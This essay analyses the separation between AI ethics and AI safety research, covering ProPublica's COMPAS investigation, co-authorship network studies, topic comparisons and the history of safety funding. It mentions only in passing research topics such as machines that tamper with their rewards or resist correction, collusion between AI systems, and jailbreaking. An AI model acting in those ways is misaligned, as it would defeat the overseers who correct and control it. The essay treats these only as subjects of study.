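*Machine Bias* made several complaints about COMPAS. Northpointe kept the calculations secret, so defendants could not challenge them. Only 20% of the people predicted to commit violent crimes went on to do so. Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Researchers most eagerly took up the complaint in the headline, that error rates differed by race.

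In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), the computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, thinks this focus on comparing groups was too narrow. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, someone could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to a score that defendants can't understand or contest. Fairness measures compare defendants with one another but don't cover what the state owes each of them. He argues that group comparisons also came to dominate research on hiring, education and welfare, and that the fairness movement has done little to prevent harm from automated decisions.

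He only partly blames the article. Computer scientists liked fairness because it gave them clean mathematical problems, lawyers could apply existing discrimination law, and companies found a statistical audit less threatening than calls to change how they operate. These attractions would have existed without ProPublica. Anyone who wanted to compare groups in tabular data could also have used the Adult and German Credit datasets. The article probably strengthened an existing tendency, and gave it a vivid example and a convenient dataset.

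*Machine Bias* very probably accelerated research on algorithmic fairness, though it did not start it. Someone would surely have found the incompatibility results without the article, since they need only short algebra, but three groups would have been less likely to publish them within months of each other. The article had less effect on the courts. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores after either the investigation or the research that followed.

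### Fairness and alignment stayed apart

The article did almost nothing to connect fairness with alignment. It examined a scoring formula that courts already used and didn't discuss more capable machines. Chouldechova wrote for people who study and use risk scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues wrote for anyone who classifies people by probability. Narayanan's list of the coalition behind algorithmic fairness includes civil rights groups, scholars, journalists, lawmakers and auditors, but no AI safety organisations.

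The separation between fairness and safety wasn't hostile. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out a month after the article and treated fairness as a neighbouring subject, so safety researchers had separated the subjects independently. Others used the investigation to make arguments that its reporters had not made. Crawford cited it in the same month as the paper, as evidence of what the worry about superintelligence was obscuring, and four years later Christian used it to argue that the subjects belonged together.

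The mathematics also suits Christian's purpose less well than the story does. Using arrests in place of crimes is a clear case of measuring something other than what people care about, and better data would help. But the impossibility results would hold even with perfect records of every crime, as long as groups reoffended at different rates and prediction remained imperfect. A court would still have to choose between scores that mean the same thing for every group and error rates that are equal across groups. An engineer can build either system, but someone else has to decide which one the public should want.

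## Who writes with whom, and about what

Later papers cited "Machine Bias" and used its data, so its influence is fairly easy to trace. The popular books left less evidence of their influence in the research literature. Publication records can still show whether ethics and safety researchers write papers together and whether they study the same problems. If these researchers had taken up the common cause that Christian described, they should be doing both.

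### A map of collaborations

In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller posted the first large map of who works with whom across the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

They first searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", "facial recognition" and "copyright". At least one term appeared in 11,831 papers. In a test on 225 papers, the safety terms appeared in 91% of the safety papers but also in 41% of the others, and the ethics terms did worse. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to screen each title and abstract and keep only papers mainly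 about one of the two subjects. Two people checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the share of its matched safety and ethics terms that were safety terms. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety (2,874), papers with only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors in the same way, based on their papers, then linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. The resulting network has 4,564 authors.

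The map uses a broad definition of safety that includes, for instance, a method for making a chatbot less likely to produce harmful text. The collection it is based on excludes preprints, company reports and forum posts. The map is therefore better evidence about how engineers working on reliability and misuse relate to researchers working on social harms than about how either group relates to people who fear extinction.

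### Is 83% a lot?

The main result is a homophily of 83.1%, which means that about five in six collaborations join two people from the same group. Some of that would happen by chance. If 60% of a population belongs to one group and 40% to the other, and people pair up at random, the share of same-group pairs is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%.

The network includes 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors, a split of about 55 to 45. If these authors were paired at random, about 51% of pairs would be within the same group. Roytburg and Miller made a similar comparison by shuffling the labels among the authors 1,000 times, and the real figure was far higher than the shuffled ones.

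The mixed authors make the result harder to interpret. There are 2,328 of them, 51% of the network, and it isn't clear where their collaborations went in the calculation. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within the group. Let a be the share of all collaborations within safety, b the share within ethics and c the share between them. If there are only two groups, c = 1 − 0.831 = 0.169. Then

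a/(a + c) = 0.735 gives a = 0.469, and b/(b + c) = 0.682 gives b = 0.362.

These add up to 0.831, the reported total, so the calculation appears to have had no third group. The two groups must include some mixed authors, because a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have written a paper together in this collection. The joint paper would have given at least one of them a term from the other side. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned mixed authors to a group.

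The labels come from the same papers as the collaborations, so co-authors tend to share a label even if they have no preference for their own side. Suppose that researchers write three papers each, toss a coin to decide whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and belong to whichever side has more of their papers. If two of them share one safety paper, each ends up on the ethics side only if their other two papers are both about ethics, which has a probability of 1/4. The chance that the two end up on the same side is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%, although nobody in the example prefers to work with their own side. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity along with any real preference, so the 51% baseline is too low, though the correct one is unknown. A fairer test would label each co-author using only the papers that the two did not write together.

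The 51% of authors labeled mixed can also overstate movement between the fields, because one incidental ethics term is enough to make a safety researcher mixed. Among authors with a single paper, about 9% are mixed. Someone who wrote five safety papers, each with a 9.5% chance of containing an ethics term, would have a 39% chance of being labeled mixed. The group therefore includes some people who do move between the fields and others who are mixed only because they have written many papers.

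Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% is good evidence that ethics and safety researchers mostly work apart. It doesn't show that the separation is unusual, because they did not measure another pair of fields. I expect any two specialties would look somewhat separate by this measure, since people who work on machine translation, for example, presumably write mostly with one another too.

### Distances and bridges

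Two researchers who have never written together may still share a co-author. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana can reach Chloe in two steps. The table gives the share of pairs that can reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
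| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9% of mixed pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0%, so much of the distance seems to come from ethics researchers being scattered. By seven steps, mixed pairs differ from the average for same-group pairs by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

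The 21.5% baseline may also be too high. Averaging the five-step figures over all pairs, with a 55/45 split, gives about 18.5%, and shuffling labels among the same authors should give the same number. The shuffle behind the baseline probably also gave labels to well-connected mixed authors. If so, the real shortfall is closer to two percentage points than five.

The other main finding is that the two fields are connected largely through a few people. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of collaborators between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the people with the most collaborators. They compared the result with what they got after shuffling the safety and ethics labels, and with a network in which everyone keeps the same number of collaborators but the links are random.

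| Share of chains that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Random links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The best-connected 5% of researchers carry 88.1% of the chains between the fields, but they would carry 86.4% if the field labels were assigned at random. The 1.7-point difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much. The links between the fields are not especially fragile either. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the top group's share fell by 37 points with the real labels and by 39 with shuffled ones.

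The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, but the analysis counts authors. The error remains in the version Roytburg and Miller published in conference proceedings in July 2026. It could lead a reader to look for a few influential interdisciplinary papers, when the result is about a few prolific people.

A smaller network suggests that such people are just as important within AI safety. Social science PhD students mapped 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, hand-picked to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often linked others. When the students asked for corrections, commenters said that 200 papers was too few and that many from fellowship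 programmes were missing. Still, if a few people who move between institutions link safety researchers to one another, their importance in linking safety and ethics needs no special explanation.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking two papers whenever they had an author in common. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2% overall and 46.5% for safety papers. By the same two-group arithmetic, a pure safety paper's links led slightly more often to pure ethics papers than to other pure safety papers. Two isolated communities would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Roytburg and Miller attribute it to a small number of authors who write in both fields and so connect whole clusters of papers. When they removed the 400 best-connected papers, homophily for safety papers rose to 62.0%, which supports their explanation.

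### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of the two literatures instead of their authors. The October 2026 version of their study covers 3,555 papers. Some of its safety papers come from 35 laboratories and institutes, such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so it includes preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out.

Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one group's papers. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparities, face recognition, or people's inability to contest automated decisions, and they were almost the only ones to involve affected people in designing systems. Only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and errors on unfamiliar inputs. Safety researchers were also nearly alone in studying collusion between AI systems and in monitoring language models'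 written reasoning.

Ethics and safety researchers also share other subjects, often for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations that a person refused a loan could understand and act on, while safety researchers want to know what a network is computing so that they can monitor or control it. When the data a system receives start to differ from its training data, safety researchers ask whether it still performs well and ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. Both groups complain about benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to. Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, used to be a safety topic and now appears in ethics papers too. The most striking overlap is in methods for learning what people value and getting machines to respect it, which is close to Christian's definition of alignment.

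Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the wording of safety papers had moved closer to that of ethics papers. This is weaker evidence of shared ideas than it looks, because researchers in both fields now write with the help of the same language models, which could make their prose more alike whatever the topic.

Ethics and safety papers rarely discuss each other's field, even when they share subjects. The researchers had a language model rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model put 95.4% of papers in the category the researchers call disengagement, one of four ways of handling the dispute. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

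These ratings are somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures are not fully independent. The instructions were also strict, since a safety paper that measured fairness counted as engaging with ethics only if it discussed that field's positions. But even if the ratings contained large errors, most papers would still be disengaged.

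Only 59 papers both engaged seriously with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. They concentrated on values. About 31% dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with learning rewards from people, compared with 10% of disengaged papers for each topic. A typical paper of this kind might be about whose preferences to use in a safety technique that trains a model on human preferences.

None of the 59 papers dealt with robustness to attack, although 20% of the disengaged papers did. Robustness is among the subjects that writers who favour a common cause most often describe as shared, but researchers almost never use it to connect the fields. Fairness shows a similar pattern, though the differences are not statistically significant. The 163 papers outside the disengaged category mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than the disengaged papers did, but offered methods for reducing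 it less often.

### How much of safety research is about catastrophe?

In their earlier paper, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh asked what safety research contains when it isn't defined by existential risk. In November 2023, they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and followed the references of 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers and kept 383.

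They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the second largest with a lack of monitoring, which includes systems that nobody can interpret. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", contained the work on machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, along with a few papers directly about existential risk. They concluded that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and power stations safer, and that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction drives away people who could contribute.

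The result depends partly on the search, which covered papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" brings in many ordinary papers on noisy data, and the databases leave out the web forums. So the review is good evidence that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, but it can't show what share of the AI safety community's effort goes to extinction risk.

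The field looks much larger under an even broader definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a machine-learning model to find articles on or close to AI safety and estimated that there were about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

### How subjects can converge while people stay apart

Two groups of researchers can study the same subjects without writing papers together. If two departments have 100 researchers each, and the number studying language models in each rises from 10 in 2020 to 60 in 2025, their subjects overlap far more than before, even if no one has written a paper with anyone from the other department.

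After ChatGPT, ethics and safety researchers probably turned to the same few systems and met the same problems, such as models that produce abusive text or drop their restrictions when a request is cleverly worded. A technology can change what a field studies within a year or two, but working relationships change more slowly because they depend on who supervised whom, which departments hired people and which conferences they attend. Ethics researchers have two conferences of their own, which supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers. Someone who publishes there has less reason to meet a safety researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum.

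Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures fit this account. They listed risks and remedies separately for each field and matched every paper to entries on those lists. The researchers behind disengaged papers were working on the other field's problems without discussing its ideas. Among disengaged safety papers, 28% of the matched entries came from the ethics lists, compared with 17% from the safety lists among disengaged ethics papers.

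Roytburg and Miller infer that the barriers between safety and ethics researchers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That inference may be premature, because two people can study the same thing and disagree about what is wrong with it. A safety researcher who makes a model refuse dangerous requests and an ethics researcher who asks who chose the list of dangerous requests would both be counted under "jailbreaking" or "human preferences". Joint conferences would help them meet, but they might still not want to collaborate.

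This kind of convergence is weak evidence that the popular books had influence. Christian argued that the fields shared technical problems, and to some extent they now visibly do. But language models would have led them to share problems even if nobody had read him, and serious engagement is rare, which suggests that few researchers took up his larger proposal to treat their work as one project.

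### The missing study of the books' citations

No one seems to have done a proper count of which researchers cited *Superintelligence*, *Weapons of Math Destruction* or *The Alignment Problem*, by field and by year. Such a count would be the most direct published evidence.

Studies of the field's growth are weak evidence of the influence of popular books. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in safety research since 2015, the year after Bostrom's book. *AI Safety for Everyone* dates the growth in its own sample from 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning was part of the cause. These dates are consistent with either the book or deep learning as an explanation.

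A better study could be modelled on *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which used a database of academic papers to trace references between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Counting citations of Bostrom could therefore understate his influence, because an engineer who chose a career after reading a philosopher's book might never have a reason to cite it in a paper about neural networks.

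The data are available in OpenAlex, an open index of hundreds of millions of scholarly works, where anyone can search for the works that cite a given item and group the results. But its yearly citation totals go back only ten years, according to its *Work object* documentation. For a book from 2014, they omit the earliest citations, which matter most for deciding whether the book came before the change. A researcher would have to collect the citing works individually and use their publication dates, after merging the records of different editions and translations.

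The counts would then need adjusting for the growth of the field. ETO estimates that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, to about four times its earlier size. If the same share of safety papers cited a book each year, its annual citations would also roughly quadruple, even though its influence hadn't grown. A better measure is the share of papers in each field that cite the book, which should rise in both fields if the book brought them together.

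Someone would also have to read the citations, because a simple count would treat even the wary mention of *Superintelligence* in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as evidence of influence. A citation that credits a book with a research question is much stronger evidence than one in a list of background reading.

Even a careful count would not establish cause. Researchers who cite Christian might start to work across the fields more often than their colleagues do, but perhaps they read him because they were already interested in both. A study could compare them with researchers who had similar papers, co-authors and employers before the book appeared, and follow both groups for several years. A comparison using readers who did not choose the book themselves would be better still. Campus groups that put a book on their reading lists in different years would make this possible, if they kept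 membership records.

A study that tests a book's effect on the field has to begin well before the book came out. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, after Bostrom, O'Neil, Tegmark and Russell had all published and after fairness papers that followed "Machine Bias" had appeared at the first FAccT conferences. Christian's book also came out in 2020, so the data include no earlier period for comparison. For the books of 2025, the data include almost nothing their readers could have written afterward, because the collection ends that year and lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences.

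## Where the money went

Grant records go back further than Roytburg and Miller's data, and some donors published their reasons for giving. The best-documented route from a popular book to new research starts with *Superintelligence*, goes through Elon Musk, and ends with 37 grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015.

### From a tweet to 37 grants

On 3 August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, Musk also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

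Five months later, from 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute gathered about 80 AI researchers, executives, economists and lawyers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, how and when people might build human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion", and law. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the same session. The organisers, who included the founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and Stuart Russell, did not admit reporters.

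The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) recalls that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting and that nearly everyone there had signed by the end. This is the organisers' account of their own success, and some of the guests, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano, were already focused mainly on AI safety.

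On 15 January the institute announced that Musk would give $10 million for research. The announcement, in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He credited the letter and didn't mention a book. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

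*Superintelligence* probably helped to interest Musk, since he was recommending it five months before he gave the money. He also cited a letter that would not have existed without the meeting, but the meeting is harder to credit to Bostrom. Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for it, was already a major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had discussed the subject with other charities in 2011, so he would have had reason to support such a meeting even without the book.

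About 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute for grants, requesting nearly $100 million in total. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners and about $7 million in awards in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which added $1,186,000. It explained that Musk's share of this first round could not exceed $6 million and that the institute had to distribute it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Under that rule, funding short projects could leave money unspent. Suppose the panel gave $1 million to one-year projects. Only $1 million of the first year's money would remain, so three-year projects with even budgets could use only $1 million in each year. The round would distribute $4 million and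 leave $2 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant avoided this problem, and many applicants also agreed to spread shorter projects over more years.

Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the round would have paid for the extra projects without its grant, though some might have found money elsewhere. It also saw a drawback to spreading the money thinly. On reviewers' advice, the institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all later progress in AI.

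### What the grants counted as safety

The institute published a summary of every project. The table sorts all 37 grants by their main aim.

| Subject | Grants | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control and human values | 13 | Learning what people want by watching them; machines that do not resist correction |
| Robustness, verification and transparency | 9 | Noticing unfamiliar inputs; proving that software is correct; robots that explain their choices |
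| Forecasting and strategy | 5 | A policy centre led by Bostrom; estimates of when superhuman AI might arrive |
| Economics | 4 | Taxes in an automated economy; trading programs and financial crashes |
| Law and ethics | 4 | Liability for autonomous machines; human control of weapons; a code of ethics for researchers |
| Training | 2 | A workshop for AI students; a summer programme for gifted teenagers |

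Some of these classifications are debatable. Three of the 13 control projects aimed to build moral rules into machines, and counting them as ethics instead would leave ten projects in control and seven in ethics. But none of the grants could reasonably be classified as being about bias between groups. The closest was a project led by Vincent Conitzer at Duke to build a system capable of moral judgement. The researchers hoped that people would compare their own judgements with the system's and notice their own mistakes, such as partiality. The project's summary doesn't mention software that treats one race worse than another.

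The dollar amounts are less complete. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, led a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that was to get $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the money. The four grants for events and training came to $448,807. That leaves about $4.6 million to $5.1 million for the other 32 projects, depending on which total is right. They averaged roughly $150,000 each, about a tenth of the amount for Bostrom's centre.

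The list put superintelligence and ordinary engineering under one heading. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed mathematical models of machines that let their programmers fix mistakes in their goals, while André Platzer wanted to make it easier to prove that automated cars and aircraft were safe. Amodei and colleagues drew much the same boundary a year later, counting robustness as part of safety and fairness as a related but separate topic. Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the first grant applications, and two of his five co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had grants from the round, though Steinhardt's was for the teenagers' summer programme. This overlap doesn't establish that the grants shaped the paper, since people who already shared an idea of safety would also have been involved in both, but it does mean that the grants and the paper are not independent evidence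 of how researchers saw the field.

One robustness project could almost have been a fairness project. Brian Ziebart, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, wanted to stop systems from being overconfident when new cases differ from old ones. The summary proposes asking what the worst case would be that still fits past experience. In symbols, the designer chooses the predictor f that makes

max over q in Q of E_q[loss(f)]

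as small as possible, where Q is the set of possible situations that fit the old data. If Q instead contained one distribution for each racial group, the same formula would protect whichever group the system served worst. Ziebart also planned to let different mistakes carry different costs, as Russell later thought Google's photo software should have done. The mathematics gave no reason to keep the subjects apart, but the summary discusses only systems that meet unfamiliar conditions.

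Discrimination may be missing from the grants for several reasons. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report from August 2015, lists topics from the institute's call for proposals, including weapons, liability, surveillance and privacy, but not discrimination. Fairness researchers may not have applied, or the panel may have turned them down. Outsiders can't check because the rejected proposals are confidential. The field was also still small at the time of the awards, which came less than a year after the first workshop on fairness in machine learning and almost a year before "Machine Bias". The people who wrote the call seem more likely to have had other problems in mind than to have excluded discrimination deliberately.

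Attendance at the Puerto Rico conference does not explain the division either. Ryan Calo gave the opening talk on AI and the law there, and the next year he co-wrote the *Nature* article in which Crawford repeated the distraction claim. The institute had also made a distraction claim when it announced the grants, with its president, Tegmark, worrying that the killer robots of the *Terminator* films distracted people "from the real issues posed by future AI".

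Open Philanthropy, a co-funder assessing its own grant, later judged that the round had made safety research seem more legitimate and had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to think about what they could contribute. The claim is plausible for people such as Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association for AI research, who received a grant to study systems that recognise what they do not know.

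### What was under way before the book

Safety research had only a few donors before 2014. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. MIRI raised $1.24 million that year, when the book came out. This was slightly less than in 2013, when a single donation of about $525,000 had increased the total.

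Open Philanthropy's own inquiry is the better test, because it began before the book and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, wrote down what changed his mind. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky (2016) describes first hearing MIRI's arguments in 2007 and finding them fascinating but unconvincing. He assumed that if machines with the wrong goals were a serious danger, computer scientists would be worried. Since they weren't, he thought they probably had a strong objection that they hadn't bothered to publish.

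In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that objection might be that MIRI imagined future AI as an agent that pursues goals, while engineers might build tools that recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and began to suspect that their colleagues had no hidden objection, but were uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious.

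Open Philanthropy began a formal inquiry in January 2014, and between February and April its staff interviewed Russell, Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. In June, shortly before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky wrote that he guessed researchers were doing too little and that, if so, he hoped to make the cause a priority.

Karnofsky nevertheless calls the book and the reaction to it the "most dramatic update" in his thinking. The reaction moved him, not the arguments. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it a clearer and more careful version of what MIRI had been saying without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a problem of aligning machines' values with ours. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and none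 of those he saw from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. The reaction therefore contradicted his guess about hidden objections.

Reports from Puerto Rico were the second big change, although Karnofsky did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. Open Philanthropy's August report draws a conclusion from the letter that looks suspicious at first. If the signatories thought loss of control worth studying, that was a reason to take it seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, their inattention was also a reason for concern. But evidence cannot support a belief however it turns out. For any hypothesis H and any event E,

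P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E),

so if E would make H more likely, its absence must make H less likely. The reasoning survives because there was a third possibility. Leading researchers could have refused to sign and given good reasons, as Karnofsky had once expected, and that should have lowered his estimate of the risk.

His account also lists causes unrelated to the book. Advances in deep learning and reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build and harder to inspect than he had assumed. MIRI had become better run. He had come to think more highly of effective altruism and of long-term, speculative projects in general. A shorter version that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016 lists the book's reception and the Puerto Rico meeting together, followed by "a variety of other fronts".

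The book's success even gave Karnofsky a reason to hold back. Open Philanthropy prefers causes that other donors neglect, and he wondered whether AI risk still qualified after the attention and Musk's gift. By 2016 he had decided that it did, and the foundation made AI risk a major priority that year. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made the case for this decision, called the cause highly neglected despite the recent media attention.

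Few donors have said so directly that a popular book changed what they funded. Karnofsky wrote his account two years later, but the June 2014 statement dates from the time and suggests that he was already leaning towards the cause. *Superintelligence* probably led Open Philanthropy to decide earlier and with more confidence. It is impossible to tell from his account whether Open Philanthropy would have started a large programme without the book, because deep learning would have kept improving and the Puerto Rico conference alone might have persuaded him.

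### Pledges, awards and spending

Totals for the field are easy to misread. Recipients may not spend a promised $10 million for years, and adding the promise to the later grants counts the same money twice. AI Impacts tried to record money in the year people did the work.

| Year | Estimated spending on AI safety |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
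| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

Spending nearly doubled in 2015, as MIRI grew and technology companies began to employ safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute's grants account for almost none of that increase in these figures, because AI Impacts assumed that the winning teams spent nothing until 2016. It assumed that they then spent 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The awards totaled $6.5 million, so the teams would have spent about $2.4 million in 2016, when total spending rose by $3.3 million. If the assumed schedule is about right, the grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference supplied well over half of that year's growth.

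These estimates are rough, particularly for companies, where AI Impacts guessed how many people worked on safety and counted $300,000 for each. A researcher who left a non-profit for DeepMind could therefore add several times their old salary to the total while doing the same work. AI Impacts was also part of the field it was measuring, since it had a grant from the 2015 round. The count covers organisations that explicitly aim to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. It leaves out near-term policy, people who work on verification or transparency for other reasons, and, by definition, fairness research.

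Spending on AI safety was small compared with ordinary public funding for computer science. One US National Science Foundation programme, on information and intelligent systems, spent $194.58 million in 2015, according to figures collected by AI Impacts, and its spending had grown by about 9% a year for two decades. Safety spending in 2015 was less than 2% of that amount. A few million dollars could therefore change the tiny safety field greatly without visibly affecting AI research as a whole.

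Later sums are much larger, but they describe different things.

| Money | What the figure counts | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, $10 million | A promise | Announced January 2015 |
| Future of Life Institute, $6.5 million | Awards to 37 teams | Up to three years from 2015 |
| AI safety organisations, $6.56 million | Estimated spending | 2016 alone |
| Ford and MacArthur foundations, $3.28 million | Awards to three AI ethics organisations | Made in 2023, for two or three years |
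| Ten American foundations, over $200 million | A promise | Announced November 2023, no timetable |
| Coefficient Giving, over $205 million | Grants for the transition to transformative AI | Since January 2024 |

The second and third rows show almost the same amount, but one covers a single programme's awards over several years and the other covers a whole field's spending in one year. The last two rows also show similar amounts, but Coefficient Giving has already given its money, while the foundations have only pledged theirs. If they spread it over ten years, they will give about $20 million a year.

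Announcements of this kind can be misleading. The FTX Future Fund made its grants in 2022 and collapsed the same year, so anyone who measured the field's growth by what donors announced that year would have overestimated what researchers had to spend.

The technical content had also changed by the time large donors made these grants. A later round from Open Philanthropy gave $15,700,072 for alignment research on deep learning, more than twice the total for the 2015 programme. Its headings were interpretability (reading a network's internal workings), measuring and forecasting risks, and better ways of using human feedback. The 2015 grants had included little interpretability work and almost no deep learning. At least one researcher won grants in both rounds, Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who had studied trading programs in 2015. Bias was not among the headings either, though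 interpretability methods could be used to look for it.

### Did ethics organisations lose money?

According to the distraction claim, some of this money and attention would otherwise have gone to harms that AI already causes. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said in October 2023 that treating existential harms as more important would shift both resources and legislators' attention.

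The table compares what the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of AI ethics organisations, awarded to three organisations in 2021 and in 2023. The three are Buolamwini's group, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. Concern about extinction became prominent between March and May 2023, so the comparison is a small test of whether these grants changed around that time. Yearly figures are each award divided by its length in years.

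| Organisation | Awards in 2021 | Per year | Awards in 2023 | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $0.11m | $1.33m over 3 years, $0.50m over 2 | $0.69m |
| AI for the People | $0.30m, $0.20m over 2 years | $0.40m | $0.35m over 2 years | $0.18m |
| DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years, $1.00m over 2 | $0.83m | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.55m |
| All three | $3.07m | $1.35m | $3.28m | $1.42m |

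Total funding rose by 7%. The amount per year of funding rose by 5%, if the one award without a stated length lasted a single year. The rise was smaller than inflation over the same period, so funding did not collapse, but it did not grow in real terms either. The Algorithmic Justice League's yearly amount rose sixfold, while the other two organisations' new awards were worth less per year than their 2021 awards.

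DAIR's three-year grant from 2021 was still running when its next one arrived, so the total of new awards in a year differs from income that year. If each foundation paid its awards out evenly, starting in the year it made them, the three organisations together received about $1.0 million in 2022, $1.9 million in 2023 and $1.5 million in 2024. These estimates show no sign of a loss in 2023, when extinction was in the news. The 2024 figure is a minimum because it includes only awards made by late 2023.

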